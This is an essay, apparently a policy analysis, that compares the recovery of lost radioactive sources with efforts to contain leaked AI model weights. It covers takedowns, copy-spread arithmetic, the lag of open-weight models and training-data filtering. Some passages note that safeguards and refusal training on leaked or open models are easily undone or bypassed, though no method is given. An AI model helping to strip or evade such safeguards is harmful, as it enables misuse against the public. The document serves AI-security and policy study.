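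A model's text output may be its closest equivalent to radiation, since it can leave a private machine and reach strangers. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could recognise its model from text alone. The better of their two methods repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in different orders, then checks which version fits the suspect text best. In their experiments on small models, a few hundred tokens were enough to identify the model.

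If the method works on large models, a developer might one day identify its stolen model as the source of a batch of fraudulent emails. Investigators would first need to suspect those emails, and a criminal could rewrite them by hand or with another model. A match would show which model wrote the text, but unlike the radiation spike beside the Australian highway, it would not show where the model was.

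## Does recovering some of what was lost reduce the danger?

After investigators find a radioactive source, someone has to remove it and store it safely. The United States has run a programme for this since the late 1990s. No government has a similar programme for model weights, although developers have tried to get leaked copies removed from the internet.

### The Off-Site Source Recovery Project

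In the 1960s and 1970s the US government distributed plutonium-239 sources under its Atoms for Peace programme. *Offsite Source Recovery Project*, by Whitworth, Witkowski and colleagues, explains that decades later many of these sources had expired safety certificates or were no longer used. GAO reported in 2003 that the Department of Energy had collected more than 1,300 of them by 1998, mainly from universities, and destroyed them chemically. The process was expensive, exposed laboratory workers to unacceptable doses of radiation and produced waste that was hard to dispose of.

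A 1985 law had also made the department responsible for disposing of the most hazardous class of low-level waste, which includes many americium, plutonium and large caesium sources. The department had no site that could take them. In 1999 it stopped destroying sources and set up the Off-Site Source Recovery Project to collect them and store them at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico until a permanent site opened.

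A collection usually starts when an owner tells the project it no longer wants a source, though a regulator can also request a collection for safety reasons. Project staff record what the source is and decide with the NRC which sources to collect first. Either the owner packs and ships the source, or project staff or a contractor go to the site to do it. Los Alamos National Laboratory then keeps the source under guard as nuclear material or, if officials waive the security requirements, stores it with other radioactive waste.

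By February 2003 the project had collected 5,294 sources from 157 sites. It expected to reach 14,309 by 2010 at a total cost of $69.3 million, or about $4,800 per source. Many of the early ones came from soil-moisture gauges, oil-exploration tools and heart pacemakers.

The 5,294 sources the project had collected were 55 per cent of those that owners had offered by then, but they contained only about a quarter of one per cent of the total activity. They held about 363 TBq, while the 4,380 still waiting held about 148,000 TBq, nearly all of it in 46 strontium-90 sources that the department had no approved way to store. A terabecquerel of americium is more dangerous than one of strontium, but not by nearly enough to close that gap. The project had also run out of secure space for plutonium-239 after collecting 15 of the 364 sources it had planned for. Two owners of such sources told GAO of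 times when people had left the storage room unlocked and open.

The office in charge mainly cleaned up old weapons sites and wanted to cut the project's budget. Congress gave the project an extra $10 million in August 2002, and the department later moved it to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which gave it a higher priority. GAO found in 2005 that the department had collected 5,529 sources in 18 months. By January 2009 the total had passed 20,000, well above the forecast for 2010.

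The number of recovered sources has since passed 48,000, from 1,770 sites in all 50 states and 29 foreign countries, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. These sources contained more than 55,500 TBq. That is much less than the activity awaiting collection in 2003, even allowing for decay. Either the 2003 figure was too high, or some of the strontium went elsewhere or stayed where it was.

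Removing a large source takes a lot of work. According to NNSA, the government worked with 60 volunteer sites across 30 states in 2025, and each removal took months or years to plan. A lorry carrying one high-activity device left Philadelphia at 1.18 in the morning to avoid disrupting traffic (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

The programme also collects American-made sources abroad. In May 2026 a Los Alamos team removed cobalt-60 from a disused cancer-treatment machine in Guatemala, and a US defence agency took it to secure storage in the United States. NNSA (2026) announced the removal on 27 August. The machines in Goiânia and Ciudad Juárez were the same general kind, but in Guatemala the authorities secured the source before it reached a scrap dealer.

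### Why owners keep sources they no longer use

The programme mostly deals with owners who know what they have and ask for help, so it prevents sources from becoming orphans more often than it finds orphans. Far less money goes to sources that are already lost or abandoned. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) reports that the NRC had spent $83,928 of its current grant for recovering orphan sources nationwide, which was capped at $150,000. NNSA expected to spend almost $59 million in the 2022 financial year on disposing of and replacing irradiators, machines that treat blood or laboratory samples with radiation, mostly from caesium.

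GAO also found that owners often keep disused sources because disposal is expensive, difficult or impossible. A broker estimated that disposing of a Category 2 quantity of caesium might cost $200,000 to $220,000. Some owners did not know about this cost when they acquired their sources. An official at one medical facility thought the facility would have kept all its caesium sources and accepted the risk without government money. Americium from abroad had no permanent disposal route. The United States had as many as 1,000 such sources in Category 3, and hundreds of them were probably disused.

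The NRC does not require owners to dispose of a disused source while they do other licensed work at the same site. It told GAO that a disused source is secure as long as its owner follows the rules. But in 2014 the NRC had warned that the longer a source goes unused, the more likely someone is to abandon it or leave it unsecured.

Free government collection keeps dangerous material out of scrapyards, but it also gives owners a reason to wait for the government to pay for disposal. GAO suggested making owners plan for disposal when they buy a source. A buyer could set money aside or pay a deposit that is refunded after proper disposal. Texas, Florida and Oregon generally require owners to dispose of a source they have not used for 24 months or explain why they need it, and Oregon also charges an annual fee for each source. By 2024 the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations on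 dirty bombs that GAO had made since 2012, and it had stopped nearly all work on them after a vote by its commissioners, according to GAO.

A deposit would help less with model weights, because deleting a file is free. The 24-month rule would work better. A developer could require partners and contractors to delete their copies after, say, 90 days without use, or explain why they still need them. This would remove forgotten copies on backup disks and old servers, which people are unlikely to think about until one is stolen.

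### How much caesium Goiânia got back

Recovery can also help after a source has broken open. Between 25 October and 19 December 1987, lorries carried contaminated soil, rubble and belongings from Goiânia to a storage site outside the city in 275 trips. Technicians estimated the caesium in each drum of waste from the radiation outside it. The IAEA puts the total recovered at about 44 TBq, including the caesium accounted for at the naval hospital that treated the worst casualties. That is about 86 per cent of the 50.9 TBq the source had contained.

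Some newspapers concluded that hundreds of curies were still loose in the city. The estimated amount recovered was about 6.9 TBq (186 curies) less than the full 50.9 TBq, but the margin of error was wide enough that all of it could have been recovered. Officials relied mainly on radiation surveys to show that the city was safe. Some caesium remained on roofs and in soil, but not in significant amounts.

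The calculation is a subtraction:

activity still loose = activity lost − activity recovered.

Every drum of contaminated soil that leaves a neighbourhood reduces the radiation there, even if the crews never find the rest. The same is true of separate sources. If a country has ten orphan sources of equal strength and recovers nine, the tenth is as dangerous as before to whoever finds it, but nine possible accidents can no longer happen. The recovered sources also do nothing to replace themselves. (Sources that thieves took are harder to get back, and the IAEA's figures suggest that a substantial share of them stay missing.)

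### What happened after NovelAI and LLaMA leaked

NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images, suffered a data breach on 6 October 2022, according to the copy of its Wikipedia article on iiab.live. The leaked files included the service's image model and the code that ran it, and people were soon sharing both.

The developer, Anlatan (2022), sent a copyright takedown notice to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, complaining that a user had posted links to the leaked software along with some of the company's code. It was the second time Anlatan had caught this user distributing its model. The notice, which GitHub published at the end of November, also listed 23 copies that other users had made of the repository (a project's folder of files). Sixteen of the copies had "NovelAI" in their names, but the original was called "ImageAI", which suggests that its owner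 had renamed it to make it harder to find.

The leaked model also seems to have spread through derivatives. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a commenter claimed that the publisher of Anything V3, a popular image model, had confessed to copyright infringement. Another user asked whether NovelAI had itself stolen artists' work to train its model. The accusation proves little, but it shows why takedowns become harder over time. Anlatan could recognise its own file, but the ownership of a model that somebody had merged with others was open to dispute.

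In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case. About a week after Meta began taking applications, a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The package held four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon available, and that someone had asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a link to one.

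Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice on 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared. The notice named one repository that helped people download the models and said that most or all of the copies other users had made of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub acted against all 403 repositories in the network. But it didn't control the torrents, so anyone who already had a link could still download the models.

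Within weeks, programmers were running the smaller models on laptops, and researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned one into a chatbot called Alpaca. Some of this work would have happened without the leak, because many researchers had Meta's permission to use the models. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence. The leak may not have been the reason, because Meta had described even the restricted release as a step towards "democratizing access". Once Llama 2 was out, people who wanted a Meta model could lawfully use a newer one, so tracking down copies of the old one made little sense.

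Microsoft also failed to recall a model in 2024. Its researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. This was a mistaken release, not a theft, but it also left copies outside Microsoft's control, even though the company knew exactly what it had released and acted the same day.

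The best-known "leaks" of 2026 did not involve weights. In April, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's servers without permission. Anthropic had also released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Competitors can learn how the tool works from that code, but they cannot run Claude with it. NovelAI, LLaMA and the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 therefore remain the main public examples of leaked weights, and all are weak by today's standards. A developer or government might try much harder to recover a more dangerous model.

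### The arithmetic of copies

Even a much greater effort would run into a problem with numbers. Suppose investigators try to delete every copy of a leaked model, and each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. If there are n copies, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − rⁿ.

| Copies | Chance that one survives if 90% of attempts succeed | Chance that one survives if 99% succeed |
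|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 99.996% |

These success rates are made up, and 99 per cent is optimistic. With 1,000 copies, keeping the chance that any survive below 5 per cent would require the chance of missing each copy to be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

A government that collects 990 of 1,000 identical orphan sources removes most of the danger. Deleting 990 of 1,000 copies of a leaked model reduces the danger less, because any of the ten remaining holders can supply new copies to everyone who lost theirs.

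The copies also multiply while investigators are deleting them. Suppose each copy leads to 0.2 new copies a day, and investigators remove 0.1 a day for each copy in existence. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(0.1t),

which doubles in about seven days. Ten copies become 1,000 in about six and a half weeks. If investigators raise the removal rate to 0.15, the doubling time increases to two weeks. The number falls only if they remove copies faster than people make them. These rates are also invented, and a real leak would probably grow very fast at first and then slow down as fewer people still wanted the file.

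Luck can help at the very beginning. In the standard mathematical model of this process, which biologists use for small populations, the chance that every copy eventually disappears is

(removal rate ÷ copying rate)ⁿ.

At rates of 0.1 and 0.2, that chance is 50 per cent if one copy exists when removals start, but only 0.1 per cent if ten do. Starting removals a few days earlier could therefore matter more than deleting far more copies later.

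### Are the deletions independent?

Both calculations assume that each copy's fate is independent of the others', which is often false. Suppose all ten copies of a model are on one cloud company's servers, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the company obeys an order to delete them. Then the chance that any survive is 10 per cent, although the formula gives 65 per cent. GitHub's action against 403 repositories shows how quickly linked copies can be removed together.

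The assumption can also make investigators too optimistic. If nine of ten holders are certain to delete their copies and the tenth is certain to refuse, the average success rate is again 90 per cent and the formula again gives a 65 per cent chance that a copy survives, but the real chance is 100 per cent. This case seems closer to what happens after a popular model leaks, because the people most determined to keep it are also the hardest to find.

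Some people organise to prevent models from disappearing. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of open models that nobody can take down. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members' archive that gives four times the usual credit to anyone who shares the only remaining copy of a model. Under this rule, each deletion makes the remaining copies more valuable to their holders, which lowers the chance of deleting the next one. The archive was small, and the original repositories for its models were still available on Hugging Face, so nobody has yet needed it to rescue a model. It also collects published models, and its members might be more cautious about a stolen model that the police were looking for.

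### What removal can still do

Removing copies can be worthwhile even if some survive. In the growth example, raising the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.15 lengthened the time ten copies took to become 1,000 from about six and a half weeks to 13, although the copies kept spreading. Those extra weeks would lengthen Toner's "adaptation buffer", which helps more against hacking than against engineered disease.

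Removal also deters companies and casual users. A company cannot easily build a product on a file that disappears from every reputable website, and the legal threat behind the takedown may worry it more than the inconvenience. Something similar seems to have happened with a collection of pirated books that AI developers used as training data. Van der Sar, in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, reports that a former Meta researcher testified to deleting a copy because of "all this litigation", though Meta disputes the researcher's account. The publishers suing Meta say the researcher also knowingly distributed the collection, so other people may still have copies.

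Casual users mostly go wherever a file is easiest to find, so a hub can reduce their number by removing it. But the hub has to do this consistently, because deleting one model achieves very little if users can easily find a similar one there. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

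None of this would stop a capable criminal, who needs only one copy and can keep it offline. The better argument for trying to recover weights is that some thefts involve very few copies. The NovelAI and LLaMA leaks are well known because people shared the weights openly, but a thief who stole weights to sell them would want to keep them scarce. So would a foreign intelligence service, which gains nothing from giving the model to its rivals. The formula gives far better odds with three copies than with 1,000. If each attempt succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of the three survives is about 3 per cent.

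Investigators must also be able to reach those copies. A foreign intelligence service may keep only three, but an American court cannot order it to delete them. Copies held by a criminal in the United States are easier to recover, because the police can seize computers and question the thief about backups. The police can never be sure that they have found everything, since no record would show that a copy on a memory stick in a relative's house was missing. A court could still require the thief to disclose every copy or face a longer sentence.

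A developer has the best chance of recovering weights from someone who received them legitimately, such as a contractor or a customer with early access. The developer knows who these recipients are, has a contract with them and may have logs of where they moved the file. The recipients could also lose a business or a job if they lied about deleting it. If Mistral had found out about its leak before the file appeared on Hugging Face, it might have needed to recover only one or two copies, from a customer it already knew how to contact.

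## Does the danger shrink with time, or by design?

Investigators never recover some lost sources, and they would probably never recover every copy of a popular leaked model. A missing source at least grows weaker each year, at a rate anyone can calculate from its half-life.

The caesium source in Goiânia had an activity of about 74 TBq in 1971. Scavengers opened it 16 years later, when the decay formula gives

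A = 74 × 2^(−16/30.17) ≈ 51 TBq,

in line with the IAEA's figure of 50.9. If the source had stayed in the abandoned clinic for another century, it would still have held about 5 TBq in 2087. That is 50 times the D value for caesium-137, so it could still have killed someone who kept it close for hours or days.

Rearranging the formula gives the time a source takes to fall to its D value, below which it is unlikely to injure anyone severely:

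t = T × log₂(A₀ / D).

| Source | Activity at the start | D value | Time to reach the D value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium-192 radiography camera | 4 TBq | 0.08 TBq | About 14 months |
| Cobalt-60 cancer-treatment machine | 150 TBq | 0.03 TBq | About 65 years |
| Goiânia caesium-137 source, from 1987 | 50.9 TBq | 0.1 TBq | About 270 years |

A regulator who has searched for a lost iridium camera for a year can reasonably give up, because the source will soon be too weak to do much harm. Caesium decays too slowly for a regulator to do the same.

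Model weights do not decay. A file copied today will work just as well in 2087 if somebody keeps it readable and has a computer that can run it. But a leaked model can still become less dangerous as published models improve, because its danger depends partly on what people could do without it.

### What an old copy can do

People keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen2.5 32B model in September 2024. The model scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, according to data collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation. By the end of January 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere had fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples, raising its score to about 60 per cent. Anyone who had kept the September file could have made the same improvement. The worked examples came from a stronger model, so progress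 in other models had made the old weights more useful.

Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Some of that drop presumably came from smaller models that could do the same work, so someone who had only an old leaked model would not have got the full saving.

The holder still has to fit the file into a computer's memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI worked out the largest model that could run on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory that cost less than $2,500. The calculation was

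memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + overhead.

With the weights rounded to about half a byte per parameter, the limit was roughly 40 billion parameters. Long tasks need more working memory, and at 20,000 tokens the limit would drop to about 25 billion. The weights alone of a leaked trillion-parameter model would take about 540 GB, the memory of 17 of these cards, which would cost around $42,000. That price would deter a hobbyist but not a criminal gang. Anyone could instead rent the hardware for a few days.

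Using a model for hacking is already cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens against a simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institute used the developers' advertised prices, so someone running the weights on rented chips might pay more or less.

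An old model can also help attackers exploit new flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The fixes revealed the flaws, so the model did not need to have learned about them in training. A leaked model that is good enough at programming could help attackers in this way for years.

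### How quickly open-weight models catch up

How much danger a leaked model adds depends on the best model that anyone can lawfully download. The newest estimate of how far such open-weight models trail closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open one, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

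The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so it grew in November even though Kimi did not get worse. If a new open model appears every three months and starts two months behind, the lag ranges from two to five months and averages three and a half. An average over time will therefore usually be longer than the lag on release day.

Epoch AI calculated such an average for every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months, up from three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. It treated an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap was six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. That length had been doubling every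 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this seems unlikely because open developers learn partly from closed models.

Open models are further behind in hacking, where a leaked model could do serious harm soon. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the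 later GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
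| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

The true gaps are probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models to themselves, and an index cannot include models that no outsider has tested.

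An average can also hide a sudden jump in one ability. The UK AI Security Institute warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the leap in hacking that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Anthropic soon concluded that one open model, GLM-5.3, had. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in late September that it was also strong at building complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous, but the five-month gap is close to Barry's estimate.

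### How long one leaked model is worth tracking

These gaps give a rough limit on how long it is worth looking for a leaked model:

useful tracking time = g + h − d,

where g is the gap, h is how long before the model's release the thief took it, and d is how long the developer takes to notice.

If a thief copies a model on its release day and the developer notices at once, investigators have about four months before an open model of similar general ability appears, and six to seven months before one of similar hacking ability does. If the thief copies the model three months before release and the developer notices a month later, investigators have about six months for general ability and eight to nine for hacking. If the developer takes six months to notice a theft on release day, investigators have almost no useful time left.

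The time can be shorter than the averages. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By that measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 when it first appeared would have been only nine weeks ahead of people who waited for a free model. A prosecution for possessing the stolen copy would hardly have begun by then. Registers of radioactive sources are worth keeping for decades partly because no one releases a free equivalent of a missing source.

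The leaked copy is no safer at the end of this period, but it matters less because everyone else can get the same ability from an open model. Radioactive decay, by contrast, removes danger from the world. People with little money may even become more dangerous over that time, since they cannot afford to run a trillion-parameter model when it leaks but can run an equally able small one on a gaming card 6 to 12 months later, so any gain in safety has to come from what defenders do in the meantime.

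The calculation also assumes that somebody will publish a model with the same dangerous ability. If governments stopped developers from publishing models that could help make a biological weapon, the gap for that ability might last for years, and a leaked copy would remain worth tracking for as long as it did. Tracking would then be most worthwhile for the few models that nobody is willing to publish. For an ordinary frontier model, the effort would be better spent in the first few weeks.

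### Replacing caesium in hospitals

Lost caesium stays dangerous for a long time, so the American government has been trying to reduce the amount in use. The caesium chloride in Goiânia crumbled and dissolved, unlike the cobalt pellets in Ciudad Juárez. Caesium chloride also binds to concrete, which makes buildings difficult and expensive to clean, according to the National Academies chapter. The Goiânia clean-up took three years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

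Hospitals use the same salt to irradiate blood before transfusions. The radiation prevents graft-versus-host disease, in which donated cells attack the patient's body, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026). X-ray machines can do the same job without radioactive material, so a scavenger who broke into one after the hospital closed would not be exposed to radiation.

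In 2014 NNSA began offering to help hospitals and laboratories replace their caesium irradiators. It pays the cost of removing and disposing of the old irradiator, about $300,000, and typically half the price of the new machine. In 2015 it identified about 750 caesium irradiators that might qualify, 420 for blood and 330 for research. Congress later set a goal of replacing all the blood irradiators by the end of 2027, but did not make replacement compulsory.

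The programme has almost met that goal. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) reported in February that 94 per cent of the blood irradiators were gone or under contract for removal. If the 2015 count is still about right, roughly 25 machines have no removal contract. The agency removed 68 radioactive devices of various kinds in 2025, bringing its total to 800. In July, NNSA (2026) declared North Dakota the fourteenth state or territory free of high-risk amounts of caesium-137, after a team removed a university's irradiator.

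Research irradiators are further behind, and the 2027 goal does not cover them. According to an undated U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet, more than 75 per cent of U.S. self-shielded caesium irradiators, counting both blood and research units, had been removed or were under contract. Removal is also risky. The contractor who contaminated the research building in Washington State in 2019 was removing a 107 TBq source under this effort. Disposing of all 750 irradiators at $300,000 each would cost $225 million, so preventing three accidents like that one, which cost over $100 million, would more than cover this.

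Hospitals in poorer countries may find it harder to switch to a safer design. Many still use cobalt-60 for cancer treatment because the electrical machines that could replace it need reliable power and skilled maintenance, according to the National Academies.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The equivalent of an X-ray machine would be a model that could do little harm even if its weights leaked. Most safeguards do not provide this protection, because someone with a stolen copy can run it without the developer's screening and monitoring, and can often cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

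Some researchers have tried to train refusals that survive later fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute says people can still easily undo current methods, and calls better ones a major area for future research.

A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 the institute tested this on biological threats with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the University of Oxford. The researchers filtered out text on the subject, trained models on what remained, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this fine-tuning as safeguards added after training, and the models did about as well as usual on other subjects. The institute adds that Anthropic also found filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

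This is probably because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to get it to answer. A filtered model never learned much of that knowledge, so the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more work and probably more expertise.

The experiment used models with only about 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a holder who already had the right documents could still get help understanding them. Filtering the vast amount of text used to train a frontier model is expensive, and mistakes either leave dangerous text in or remove useful text. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but the institute notes that the public does not know what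 methods they use or how well these work.

Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. A model can be useful to nearly all its users without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a developer that removed enough knowledge to prevent hacking would probably end up with a worse programming tool.

Filtering has one advantage over replacing irradiators. NNSA has to arrange each irradiator's removal separately, but anything a developer leaves out of a model is missing from every copy, including copies the developer does not know about. Although easy copying makes leaked models hard to recover, it does not weaken this protection. However, a filter cannot be applied to a model that has already leaked, so the developer has to decide before training whether to filter.

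### Which developers would accept the loss

American hospitals had good reasons to replace caesium blood irradiators with X-ray machines. The X-ray machines treat blood equally well for hospitals' purposes, the government shared the cost, and a hospital without caesium no longer needs the security that caesium requires. A developer has less reason to filter its training data, because it pays for the work itself and gets a model that can do less.

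Developers that publish their weights have the most reason to filter, since they cannot add safeguards afterwards. Some do make concessions to safety. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason for a delay. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training would still protect a copy on somebody else's computer, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in most of their simulated tests. After a delay of some weeks, Z.ai still released a model whose main attraction was its skill with computer security.

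Developers of closed models have less reason to filter training data, because they can screen requests on their own servers and may see little point in making the model itself weaker. Screening stops working once the weights leak, and filtering is then one of the few protections left. These developers also have the most capable models, whose theft would matter most.

A developer could train a filtered version of a model for most customers and a second version, which had learned the dangerous biology, for a few approved laboratories. The developer could keep the second version at one or two heavily guarded sites and send the filtered weights to the many data centres that serve the public. A leak from one of those data centres would then be much less serious. Training two models costs more, although the developer might save money by training them together and adding the dangerous material to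 only one at the end.

Governments could encourage data filtering with the kind of incentives they gave hospitals. They could require the strictest security only for unfiltered models, so developers that filtered their data would save on guards, hardware and staff checks. Auditors would first have to confirm that fine-tuning could not easily restore the missing knowledge. Governments could also pay for shared filters, since smaller developers may not be able to build their own.

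Even then, the benefit would depend on what other developers did. Replacing 94 per cent of the blood irradiators removes most of the danger they pose, because the few that remain cannot be copied. But if nine developers filter their models and a tenth publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge can download that one.
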